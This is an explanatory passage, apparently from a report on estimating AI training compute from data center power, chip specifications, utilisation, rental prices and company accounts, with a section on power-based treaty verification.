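The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act will require utilities to report the electricity they sell to data centers separately, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026), written when the Senate passed the bill. President Trump signed it on 3 December 2026 (The White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). A Taiwanese news report, *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026), adds that EIA must amend its existing Form 861 to include computing loads. If EIA publishes these sales for each utility, they could be more informative than the national survey, because some small utilities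 may serve only one large data center. In places with many data centers, such as Northern Virginia, the figure would combine AI with ordinary cloud computing and cover several owners.

FERC has also approved a proposal that utilities report customers of 50 MW or more to a registry of large loads, according to 商傳媒. The rule applies in PJM's area, which covers much of the eastern United States. A 50 MW threshold would include all the best-known AI sites, but a company could run more than 28,000 H100s and stay below it, even with a peak PUE of 1.2.

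The European Union already requires reporting at a lower threshold. Under the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must report their IT power and annual energy use, among other things, to an EU database. The first reports were due in September 2024. The regulation provides for publishing only national and EU-wide totals, so European officials may be able to see data for individual sites, but outside researchers can't.

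### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

These electricity reports mostly give energy in megawatt-hours, while cooling units, generators and substations indicate capacity in megawatts. A data center with a capacity of 230 MW, the estimate for the Omaha building, would use about 2.0 million megawatt-hours a year if it ran at full power for all 8,760 hours. Real sites use less, typically averaging 60% to 80% of capacity according to Epoch AI. At 70%, this one would use about 1.4 million megawatt-hours a year.

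An analyst who saw only that annual figure and divided it by the 8,760 hours in a year would get 161 MW. That is the correct average power, but it is 30% below the site's capacity. Dividing 161 MW by 60% to 80% gives a range of 201 to 268 MW, which includes the true value. The analyst must also know when the site opened. If it opened on 1 July, the same equipment would use half as much energy over the calendar year, and the capacity estimate would also be halved.

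The correction for cooling also has to use the annual PUE, 1.09 for Google, instead of the peak ratio of 1.2. For a facility that draws 161 MW on average, the annual ratio gives 148 MW for the computing equipment, while the peak ratio would give only 134 MW.

### Rated and measured power

Servers rarely draw the full power their manufacturers rate them for, which accounts for part of the difference between capacity and consumption. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty*, studied servers with eight H100s, rated at 10.2 kilowatts. They combined measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory with benchmark data from the cloud company Sustainable Metal Cloud. The table gives the results for five training jobs.

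| Training job | Servers | Average (kW) | Peak (kW) | Average as share of rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 13 billion parameters | 1 | 7.79 | 8.42 | 76% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 8 | 7.73 | 8.73 | 76% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 64 | 7.67 | 8.45 | 75% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 64 | 5.91 | 8.76 | 58% |
| Image classifier, small batches | 1 | 4.60 | 5.02 | 45% |

The heaviest jobs peaked at around 8.5 kilowatts and averaged no more than 76% of the rated power. Even a stress test that ran all of a server's processors at their maximum drew only 8.4 kilowatts. Averages fall below peaks partly because chips wait for results from one another. The image classifier used much less power because its chips spent much of their time waiting for data from memory.

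Estimating energy from the server's power rating therefore gives too high a figure. For a cluster of 20,000 H100s training a model for 90 days, Newkirk and colleagues use their measurements to predict an average of 7.3 kilowatts per server and a total of 49 gigawatt-hours, including cooling and electrical losses. The rating gives 68 gigawatt-hours, almost 40% more. Across their test jobs, estimates from the server rating were off by 37% on average. Estimates from the chips' rating alone were off by 27%, because they left out the rest of the server. Their own model, in which power rises with the amount of computing and then levels off, had an average error of about 11%.

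The same mistake leads an outsider who starts from a meter reading to underestimate the number of chips. The 2,500 servers in the example draw 18.25 MW during training. Dividing that by the rated 1,275 watts per chip gives about 14,300 chips, 28% fewer than the actual 20,000.

Rated power may be the right divisor when the evidence is cooling or generator capacity, because a cautious builder sizes this equipment for the servers' rating. But a builder who has measured the servers may plan for a peak of 8.8 kilowatts each and fit about 16% more of them into the same building. Outsiders usually can't tell which approach an operator took. Electricity planners have similar trouble working out how a site's claimed capacity relates to its actual demand. One at a Virginia utility asked Newkirk and colleagues "how much demand is that really?" about a site that claims 100 MW.

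The 76% figure may also not apply to commercial training runs or newer hardware. The largest job in the study used 512 chips, while commercial runs use tens of thousands, and chips may spend more time waiting for one another in a bigger cluster. The measurements also cover only one generation of chip. Newer racks use liquid cooling, which lets chips run faster and may bring them closer to their ratings.

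### How much of the world's compute the site databases cover

Adding up site-by-site estimates doesn't give a world total, because analysts don't know of every site. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, largely from company announcements and public rankings. They compared the systems' combined performance with estimates of chip production and sales, and concluded that the dataset captured 10% to 20% of the world total.

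The dataset covered prominent systems much better, including about half of those used for the 25 largest known training runs. But it had few of Google's TPUs, because Google mostly keeps them for its own use and publishes little about where they are. The researchers also left out any system with less than 1% of the performance of the leading one. In March 2025 the leading system was the original Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so clusters of fewer than about 2,000 H100s were excluded.

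Epoch AI's data center hub, which relies more on satellite images and permits, covers much more. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the hub included 46% of the world's operating AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because two estimates are uncertain: the compute at known sites, which comes from the cooling and chip models, and the world total, which comes from sales. If the sales estimate is too high, coverage will look lower than it is.

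Some of the gap is deliberate, because the hub concentrates on the United States and, with some exceptions, on data centers that opened in 2024 or later. This leaves out many older buildings that still hold AI chips. The hub also prioritizes large sites. Sites below 100 MW attract less news coverage and are harder to recognize from above, especially when the chips are in an existing city building. Together these smaller sites could hold a great deal of compute, since twenty with 50 MW of IT power each would match New Carlisle.

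Unusual cooling makes capacity hard to estimate even at large sites. Operators often keep water-cooled chillers indoors, and standard Amazon data centers have no obvious fans outside, though one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover that design. Analysts can still recognize the buildings if they have seen others like them. Epoch AI found an Amazon site in Madison County, Mississippi, by looking for freshly cleared land and then matching the buildings to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. This method works well for companies that repeat a design, but it would probably miss a one-off building with indoor cooling.

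Missing sites are therefore likely to differ from known ones, so scaling up from the hub is risky. Dividing the hub's 15.1 gigawatts of IT power by 46% gives a world total of about 33 gigawatts. But the 46% is a share of compute, not power. If the missing sites are mostly older and provide fewer H100e per megawatt, the true total is higher.

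## How the compute behind one megawatt changes over time

A megawatt of IT power supports about three and a half times as much computing capacity in a building full of Nvidia's GB200 chips as in one full of A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020. Estimators can't separate this gain from growth in the fleet using power readings alone, so they have to work it out from hardware specifications and sales records.

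### From one chip to one megawatt

For a single type of chip, the conversion factor is

H100e per MW = 1,000,000 × H100e per chip / (server watts per chip × 1.14)

where 1.14 is the allowance for equipment outside the servers. Epoch AI puts the GB200's share of its server's power at 1,833 watts. Multiplying by 1.14 gives 2,090 watts, so a megawatt runs about 479 of these chips. At 2.53 H100e each, they provide 1,211 H100e.

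| Hardware | Server power per chip (W) | IT power per chip (W) | H100e per chip | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 813 | 926 | 0.32 | 340 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,275 | 1,453 | 1 | 688 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1,833 | 2,090 | 2.53 | 1,211 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1,944 | 2,216 | 2.53 | 1,142 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Not given | 871 | 0.66 | 754 |
| Google's TPU fleet (v5 and later) | Not given | Not given | Not given | 1,009 |

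The A100 doesn't support 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so its row uses the chip's 8-bit integer rate. Google's row is an average over several chip generations.

The number of H100e per megawatt doubled from the A100 to the H100 and rose another 76% with the GB200. It then fell 6% with the GB300, which needs 6% more power than the GB200 but has the same 8-bit speed.

Compute per megawatt also depends on who designed the chips. Trainium2 reached customers about two years after the H100 but provides only 10% more H100e per megawatt than the H100 does. Cottier and Bye's figures for Huawei's Horinger site work out to about 480 H100e per megawatt, so an analyst who assumed the site used H100s would overestimate its compute by more than 40%.

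Epoch AI's 90% range for the 1.14 allowance runs from 1.00 to 1.35, which gives the H100 a factor from 784 down to 581. But if the true allowance is the same for every Nvidia server, an error in it changes all four Nvidia rows by the same percentage, and the GB200 still provides 76% more compute per megawatt than the H100. Estimators can therefore estimate the improvement from one Nvidia chip to another more precisely than the factor for either one.

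### Why a fleet changes more slowly than its newest chip

Most fleets contain several generations of chip. The factor for a whole fleet is the average of the factors for its chips, weighted by each type's share of the fleet's IT power:

fleet factor = s₁ × f₁ + s₂ × f₂ + ...

where s is a type's share of the power and f is its H100e per megawatt.

Suppose a company runs 1 gigawatt of H100s and adds 1 gigawatt of GB200s. The H100s provide 688,000 H100e and the GB200s 1,211,000, for a total of 1.9 million across 2,000 megawatts. The fleet factor rises from 688 to 950 H100e per megawatt, or 38%, which is half the 76% difference between the two chips. Epoch AI's mix of Nvidia chips for the end of 2025 is very close to this example, with 1.48 Hopper chips for each Blackwell. The Blackwells therefore use 49% of the power, and the average is 945 H100e per megawatt.

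Sales databases list chips and H100e, so it is easy to weight by those instead of by power. GB200s make up half of the example fleet's power, 41% of its chips and 64% of its H100e. Weighting by chips would give a factor of 903, which is 5% too low, and weighting by H100e would give 1,022, which is 8% too high.

If the company then added another gigawatt of GB200s, the factor would rise only 9%, to 1,037. Adding a gigawatt of GB300s instead would raise it 7%, to 1,014, even though the GB300 is less efficient than the GB200. New chips raise a fleet's factor whenever they are more efficient than its existing average.

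How quickly the average catches up depends on how fast the fleet is growing:

new fleet factor = old factor + share of power that is new × (factor of the new chips − old factor)

If a fleet of H100s triples its power in a year by adding GB200s, two-thirds of its power is new and its compute-per-megawatt factor reaches 1,037. If its power grows by only 20%, a sixth is new and the factor reaches 775. Data from slow-growing companies are therefore of little use for estimating how the factor changes at fast-growing ones.

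Compute per megawatt can also change while a building's power capacity stays the same. A company that replaced the H100s in a 100 MW building with GB200s would raise the building's computing capacity from 69,000 to 121,000 H100e. If the new chips used the whole 100 MW, an outsider watching the cooling equipment or the electricity meter would probably see no difference.

The same formula works for fleets that mix suppliers. Epoch AI's central assumption is that, at the end of 2025, Trainium2 used 52% of Anthropic's power, while Nvidia chips and TPUs used the rest and provided 977 H100e per megawatt. That gives a fleet average of about 860 H100e per megawatt. The split is partly guesswork, but raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity by only 15%, because the two groups of chips provide fairly similar compute per megawatt.

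### What counts as compute

All the factors so far are based on 8-bit operations. Counting something else can give a very different trend for the same chips. The table compares a megawatt of GB300s with a megawatt of H200s, which have the same arithmetic speed and server power as H100s but more memory.

| What is counted | GB300 relative to H200, per megawatt |
|---|---|
| 16-bit operations | 1.7 times |
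| 8-bit operations | 1.7 times |
| 4-bit operations | 5.0 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.1 times |
| AI agents served | 24 times |

Both chips run 16-bit numbers at half their 8-bit speed, so the first two rows are the same. The speed difference matters only when a developer changes format. Moving a training run from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the peak rate of the same chips at the same power.

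The 4-bit row is higher because Nvidia designed its newest chips partly for that format. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the B200 and 13,500 trillion for the B300, two and three times those chips' 8-bit rates. Hopper chips have no 4-bit floating-point mode, so the comparison uses their 8-bit rate. The GB300 performs about 40% more 4-bit operations per megawatt than the GB200, although it performs 6% fewer 8-bit operations.

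Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory, and it often limits how fast a chip can generate text. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, the H200 reads 4.8, and the B200 and B300 both read 8. A company that switched from H100s to H200s would therefore have had 43% more bandwidth per megawatt with no change in H100e. Nvidia's accounts combine sales of the two chips, so Epoch AI had to estimate the changeover with an S-shaped curve anchored to six public data points.

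The last row comes from a benchmark by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models and hardware. The benchmark replays recorded sessions of AI coding agents and measures how many agents a system can serve at once while still replying to each fast enough. The hardware news site Wccftech reports 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200. These are megawatts of measured power, not rated power. The results per chip imply that each GB300 drew about 940 watts during the test, less than half its server rating. Multiplying 61,400 by a data center's rated megawatts would therefore give more than twice as many agents as its chips could serve.

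Results like these also depend heavily on the AI model. Nvidia reports that the GB300 delivers up to 15 times the H200's output per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and up to 80 times on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. Both figures are a vendor's best cases. Memory probably explains much of the difference between them. Eight H200s, the usual number in a server, have 1.13 terabytes of memory. Even at 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Pro takes up 0.8 terabytes, which leaves a little room for users' conversations. Kimi K3 needs 1.4 terabytes, so it has to be split across servers with slower links between them. A GB300 rack joins 72 chips with fast links and has enough memory for either model.

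The measured growth of the world's chip stock also depends on the metric. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, used Epoch AI's chip sales data for both figures mentioned earlier, the 4.6-fold growth in capacity to run agents and the 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit compute. Agent capacity per H100e therefore grew by 77%. If, for illustration, the stock's total power doubled over the year, compute per megawatt rose 30% and agent capacity per megawatt rose 130%. The gap between the two measures is much smaller than in the table because the world's stock still includes many older chips, and because Li used a different index, from *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026).

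Agent capacity can grow even when nobody buys a chip. Nvidia improved its results on MLPerf, an industry benchmark, 2.7-fold through software alone, according to The Decoder. Software doesn't change H100e, which is a theoretical peak taken from a data sheet, so any gain from better training software belongs in the utilisation term.

The 8-bit operation is a sensible unit for estimating training compute for now, because Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers. If developers moved to 4-bit training, the peak rate of a GB300 fleet would triple, but an H100 fleet's would stay the same. Estimators would then need a new unit, or at least a different conversion factor for each chip.

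### Compute per dollar

Compute per dollar also changes over time, at nearly the same rate as compute per megawatt, at least for purchases of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed. Its central prices from the revenue method are about $19 per watt of IT power for the H100, $18 for the GB200 and $19 for the GB300, so a billion dollars buys 50 to 56 megawatts' worth of any of these chips. Purchase spending is therefore a poor check on a compute estimate based on power, because a wrong guess about the chip mix produces a similar error in estimates from either source.

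AI chips' performance per dollar improves in bursts. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), it has grown by 49% a year since 2023, but it was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. An estimator who applied 49% a year from the start of 2023 would have overestimated the compute behind each dollar by about 80% in mid-2024. The 49% rate is adjusted for inflation, but the dollar figures companies report are not. With 3% inflation, the growth rate to apply to those figures is about 45%.

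For developers that rent their chips, the rental price matters more. A year's spending divided by the hourly price of an H100e, and then by the 8,760 hours in a year, gives the average capacity rented in H100e. Epoch AI reports that one-year rentals of an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. By August 2025, three-year rentals cost $1.30 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis' survey.

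| Price per H100e-hour | Capacity rented for $1 billion a year |
|---|---|
| $3.00 | 38,000 H100e |
| $2.20 | 52,000 H100e |
| $1.30 | 88,000 H100e |

The same spending therefore indicates 2.3 times as much capacity at the last price as at the first. Part of that increase is misleading, because the last price is for a three-year rental and longer contracts are usually cheaper.

In the August 2025 survey, a GB200 rented for $3.30 an hour, which is also $1.30 per H100e. A GB300 cost $3.96 an hour, or about $1.57 per H100e. The price per H100e had fallen a great deal since 2023 because competition had brought down the price of old chips, but customers who chose the newest chips in 2025 didn't get cheaper 8-bit compute. Competition can't improve compute per megawatt in the same way, because an H100 still needs as much power as it did when new.

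Long contracts slow the fall in the average price a developer pays, much as old chips slow the change in a fleet's power factor. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on a contract signed at $3 per H100e-hour and another $1 billion on one signed at $1.30. The first provides 38,000 H100e and the second 88,000, for a total of 126,000. Using the simple average of the two prices, $2.15, would give only 106,000. The correct average is $1.81, because the cheaper contract supplies most of the hours.

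### How much of the drift estimators can predict

For Nvidia chips already on sale, estimators can calculate the average factor with reasonable confidence from hardware specifications and sales records. For other years or unknown fleets, they need a trend. According to Epoch AI's summary of findings by Pilz and colleagues, the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025 while their power needs doubled annually, so performance per watt improved by about 25% a year. In the first table, the improvement from the A100 in 2020 to the GB200 in late 2024 averages 33% a year. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI also give 33%, from about 515 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2023 to 916 two years later, but this isn't separate evidence because Epoch AI calculated OpenAI's capacity from its power using the same chip specifications.

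Growth of 25% to 35% a year in compute per megawatt is therefore a reasonable assumption for a large fleet. After three years, estimates based on the two ends of that range differ by 26%. The trend is much less reliable for the newest chip alone. Adding 33% to the GB200's compute per megawatt would have predicted about 1,610 H100e per megawatt for its successor a year later, the GB300, which provides 1,142.

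Deployment delays are harder to predict, and they tend to affect the newest chips most. Suppose the company with 1 gigawatt of H100s has bought 1 gigawatt of GB200s, but only half of the GB200s are running. Its fleet then has 1,500 megawatts running and about 1.29 million H100e. An analyst who knew the operating power but took the chip mix from sales would use the factor of 950 and get 1.42 million, which is 10% too high. In Epoch AI's model of OpenAI, uncertainty about the lag alone can move the factor from 17% below its central value to 16% above.

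Sales records also don't show which customers got which chips. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's additions matched the mix of all Nvidia's sales, adjusted for the lag. This is reasonable for such a large customer, but a developer with early access to Blackwell chips would have more compute per megawatt than the average, and one that rented older chips would have less. Designers of custom chips also don't always publish the specifications. Amazon hasn't released official power figures for Trainium2 servers, so Epoch AI allows the factor of 754 to be about 15% lower or 20% higher.

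For a chip that isn't yet in use, an estimator may have only an advertised speed. Wccftech lists Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, at 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Converting that to H100e requires the ratio of 4-bit to 8-bit speed, which was two for the GB200 and three for the GB300. Each Rubin chip would equal 12.6 H100s at a ratio of two, or 8.4 at a ratio of three. The estimator would still need the server's power to calculate H100e per megawatt.

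## From installed capacity to operations spent on training

A million H100e have a peak rate of 1.979 × 10^21 operations per second. If they run at 35% of that peak and spend half their time on training, then in a year they perform

1.979 × 10^21 × 0.35 × 0.5 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds = 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP

Outsiders have to estimate capacity, utilisation and the training share. In the table, one estimate varies at a time, over an illustrative error range.

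| Term | Central value | Range | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1 million H100e | 740,000–1.35 million (×1.35 either way) | 8.1 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^28 |
| Utilisation | 35% | 25%–49% (×1.4) | 7.8 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^28 |
| Training share | 50% | 33%–75% (×1.5) | 7.3 × 10^27 to 1.6 × 10^28 |

Independent errors combine here as they do in the chip-sales estimates. The natural logarithms of the three factors are 0.30, 0.34 and 0.41. Their squares add up to 0.37, and the square root of that is 0.61, the logarithm of 1.8. The estimate is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 1.8 either way, which gives a range of 6 × 10^27 to 2 × 10^28 operations. In the worst case, with all three errors in the same direction, the factor would be 2.8.

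A perfect chip count would narrow the uncertainty factor only from 1.8 to 1.7, while knowing the exact training share would narrow it to 1.6. An estimator who already has a decent capacity figure may therefore gain more from a securities filing that helps estimate the training share than from better satellite images.

The errors may not be fully independent. If a developer runs more experiments than the estimator assumes, its training share is higher than estimated but its average utilisation is probably lower, so those two errors partly cancel.

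### Why chips run far below their peak

A chip can run at its peak rate only while it has data to work on, and real chips spend much of their time waiting for data. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second but can read only 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second from its memory. To run at its peak rate, it has to perform about 295 operations for every byte it reads.

Pre-training comes reasonably close to a chip's peak speed because the chip applies each parameter, one of the numbers that make up the model, to thousands of words at once. Generating text requires the chip to read much more memory per operation. To write one token, a word or part of a word, for a single user, the chip reads every parameter and performs about two operations with each. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, so the chip performs about one operation per byte and can't exceed about 0.3% of its peak.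 Serving 64 users at once raises the limit to about 22%. Baker and colleagues put utilisation at between below 1% and around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and how well the developer has written the software.

Communication between chips also takes time. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers split it across several, and Newkirk and colleagues note that each way of splitting it affects utilisation differently. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic of one layer and exchange results before the next layer can begin. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers, and the chips with later layers are idle until the earlier ones pass on their results.

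Training runs on large clusters are also interrupted often. Meta's technical paper on Llama 3 reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, about one every three hours, although the job still made progress more than 90% of the time. Strictly, the hours lost to interruptions belong in the time term, because utilisation applies only while a job runs. An estimator has to subtract them exactly once, either there or in the utilisation term.

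Reinforcement learning lowers utilisation further because it mixes text generation with training. The model writes many attempts at a task, and a program or another model scores them before the chips update the parameters. If generation takes 80% of the chip-hours at 5% utilisation and the updates take the other 20% at 35%, average utilisation is 11%. As developers move more of their compute to reinforcement learning, the same fleet performs fewer training operations.

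### Measured values

Published measurements mostly cover pre-training. The table gives results from Meta's paper and DeepSeek's report on its V3 model, both from 2024. The last two rows are calculated by dividing all the operations in a job by all its chip-hours.

| Workload | Chips | Number format | Share of that format's peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, pre-training | 8,192 H100s | 16-bit | 43% | 22% |
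| Llama 3 405B, pre-training | 16,384 H100s | 16-bit | 41% | 20% |
| Llama 3 405B, training on very long texts | 16,384 H100s | 16-bit | 38% | 19% |
| Llama 3 405B, whole job | 30.8 million H100-hours | 16-bit | 35% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3, whole pre-training | 2.66 million H800-hours | Mostly 8-bit | 17% | 17% |

Whole-job utilisation is lower for Llama because the chip-hours probably include restarts and less efficient stages. Outsiders need this figure because they start from a count of chips and months, not from the speed of a job that is running well.

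DeepSeek trained mostly with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the peak rate, but its chips performed about as many operations per second as Meta's. Doubling the peak rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a chip does twice as much useful work. The comparison isn't exact, because the H800 has slower links between chips than the H100 and the two models have different designs.

By these measurements, the 35% utilisation in the round case is optimistic. At 20% of the 8-bit peak, a million H100e with a training share of half would perform 6.2 × 10^27 training FLOP a year, close to the bottom of the range above. Newer hardware and software may have raised utilisation since 2024, but neither source includes measurements of reinforcement learning at scale or of the small experiments that take up much of a developer's compute.

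For those workloads, estimators rely on assumptions. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 5% to 20% utilization for reinforcement learning in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are 10% and about 3%, so the same operations would need roughly three times as many chip-hours under the appendix's assumption. This factor of three in one stage of training is larger than the whole error calculated for the round case.

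### Why electricity use says little about utilisation

If a chip's power rose in proportion to its useful arithmetic, an outsider could convert electricity into operations without knowing the utilisation. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, rely on this assumption to convert the other way, from operations to electricity and then to carbon emissions. They multiply a chip's rated power by its utilisation to get its actual power, and divide the operations by the same utilisation to get the training time, so utilisation cancels out.

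If power draw were proportional to utilization, a chip running at 41% of its peak would draw 41% of its rated power. But the heavy training jobs that Newkirk and colleagues measured averaged about 75% of the server's rated power. Wang and colleagues give an uncertainty of ±40% for the total emissions from training 5,227 openly published models, and outsiders know much less about closed models.

Power draw is a poor guide to how many operations a chip performs, partly because the chip also uses electricity to move data and loses some to leakage whatever it is doing. Suppose a chip draws 530 watts while training at 40% utilisation and 420 watts while generating text at 5%. It draws only about a fifth less power when generating text, even though it performs seven-eighths fewer operations per second.

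Baker and colleagues explain that raising a chip's clock speed increases its operations per second proportionally but its power use by more. Identical chips can therefore use different amounts of energy for the same number of operations, depending on how the owner sets them up and cools them.

To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again later. Metered energy includes the energy used for these repeats. Engineers use two measures of utilisation: model FLOP utilisation, which counts only the operations the model requires, and hardware FLOP utilisation, which also counts the repeats. Google reported 46% and 58% respectively for PaLM, a language model it published in 2022, so about a fifth of the operations its chips performed were repeats.

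Newkirk and colleagues' model predicts power from operations with an average error of about 11%. Inverting the model to estimate operations from power would produce a larger error, because where power levels off, a small error in the power reading corresponds to a large error in the operations.

### Inferring operations from measured power

Baker and colleagues nevertheless propose a way to use power, for a treaty verifier who can install sensors inside a data center. The formula adds up the work over the period from a to b:

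operations = ∫ P(t) × E(M(t)) dt

P is the power that the AI chips draw at time t. E is their efficiency, the number of operations they perform per joule (one watt for one second). E depends on M, a set of measurements of the conditions at time t.

Suppose a chip draws 600 watts for a day, using 52 million joules. If tests on a similar chip show 6 × 10^11 operations per joule for the declared workload, the estimate would be about 3.1 × 10^19 operations. If the chip was running a different workload, at 1.5 × 10^11 operations per joule, it performed a quarter as many.

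Baker and colleagues suggest that M could include the chips' active hours, power, temperature and wear, the available cooling, and reference measurements from known workloads. Magnetic sensors might also help. They acknowledge that finding the right set of measurements "is not straightforward", but think the errors could be small once the verifier knows the workload.

That condition is hard to meet, because a dishonest owner would hide the workload. The readings may only narrow the possibilities to a list, such as one number of operations if the chips were training and another if they were generating text. The owner would then have to prove which was true.

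An owner can hide computation even when the menu of possible workloads for each server is correct. Suppose the readings from server A are consistent with 100 units of training or 200 of text generation, while those from server B are consistent with 200 of training or 100 of generation. The owner generates text on A and trains on B, for a total of 400 units, but declares training on A and generation on B, which hides 200 of them. Baker and colleagues propose rejecting declarations that assign work inefficiently, since an honest owner would normally put each job on the server that suits it.

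The verifier must then compare the measured operations with the declared ones, and repeated calculations again complicate the comparison. A verifier who ignored them would find about a fifth of the operations in a job like PaLM's unexplained, even though Google had hidden nothing. A treaty could limit recalculation, but that would make training less efficient.

An alternative avoids power-based operation counts. The verifier counts the hours during which chips were active and checks whether the declared training, at a realistic utilisation, would take that long:

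chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10^25 operations on H100s at 16-bit precision. A verifier who assumes 45% utilisation would calculate that the run took 6.2 million chip-hours. If the developer actually achieved 35%, it took 8.0 million, so an honest developer with mediocre software would have 1.8 million chip-hours to explain. Assuming a lower utilisation would avoid this false alarm, but a developer with better software could then use the spare hours for undeclared training.

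The accuracy of either method depends on where the sensors go. A few ordinary meters can measure a whole building, but the verifier then has to subtract the power used by cooling equipment and ordinary processors. Measuring each AI chip avoids that subtraction, but may require altering the servers to put a device between every chip and its power supply. Baker and colleagues describe the technical problems as unsolved, so the formula is still a research proposal.

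### Training, experiments and serving users

Company accounts are the best evidence of what share of compute goes to training. The newest are in Anthropic's IPO filing. Compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Downing reports that less than a third of the 2026 total went to serving customers, so about $6 billion or more went to other uses, mainly research and development.

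If the rest was all research and development, Anthropic's training share was above 67%, compared with about 60% for 2025. The rise may partly reflect different accounting. Epoch AI derived the 2025 cost of serving users from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue, which implies costs of $2.7 billion. Those costs can include items other than compute, such as customer support. If they did, the training share for 2025 was higher than 60%.

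OpenAI's 2024 figures need a different adjustment. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, the company spent $3 billion on compute for training and $1.8 billion on serving users. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and brings the training share to 74%. Assuming three years would raise the share to 77%, and ignoring the adjustment would lower it to 69%. The spending figures come from investor documents of September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection.

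Comparing the two companies is harder because both also sell their models through cloud partners. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic records all the revenue from those sales and pays for the compute. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue and didn't pay for the compute, so the $1.8 billion excludes Microsoft's spending on serving OpenAI's models. If that spending were, say, $1 billion, OpenAI's 2024 training share would fall from 74% to 64%. Whether to include it depends on the question. It is of little use for estimating how much OpenAI could have trained, because OpenAI may not have been able to move those chips to research.

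Only part of research and development spending goes to the final training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu estimated that share for three companies. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they took research spending from stock-market filings and compared it with the models each company released about a quarter later.

| Developer | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
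|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, which makes the three companies look fairly similar. MiniMax's true share without Hailuo is probably higher, because the calculation removes the cost of Hailuo's final runs but leaves its research costs in the total. Denain and Wu also consider whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what works, but three companies are too few to answer that question.

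The final runs' share of operations is probably higher than their share of spending. Experiments involve more failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so each dollar spent on them buys fewer operations. If OpenAI's final runs had 35% utilisation and everything else had 15%, the final runs would account for 20% of the operations, about twice their share of the spending.

Under the same assumption, average utilisation across all of that work would be 17%, so an estimator who applied 35% to the whole research budget would get about twice the correct total. Estimates of a developer's training compute should therefore use the average utilisation of all its research work, even though most published measurements cover only the best-run jobs.

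### Why the total says little about the largest run

In the round case, a developer with one million H100e could use 100,000 of them for a 90-day run at 35% utilisation. That run would use 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about 5% of the year's training total of 1.1 × 10^28. A 90-day run on the whole fleet at the same utilisation would use 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP, or about half the total. The size of the largest run can therefore differ by a factor of ten for the same yearly total.

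The year's total training compute sets an upper limit on the size of any run completed within that year. If the high estimate of the total is 2 × 10^28 FLOP, the largest run used no more than that. This limit is too loose to help much with a rule whose threshold is 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

OpenAI's recent models show how misleading total capacity can be as a guide to training compute. The company's reported capacity tripled in 2024 and tripled again in 2025. Yet Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Before GPT-5, each whole-number generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. An outsider who scaled up the estimate for GPT-4.5 in line with OpenAI's capacity would have predicted an increase instead of a decrease.

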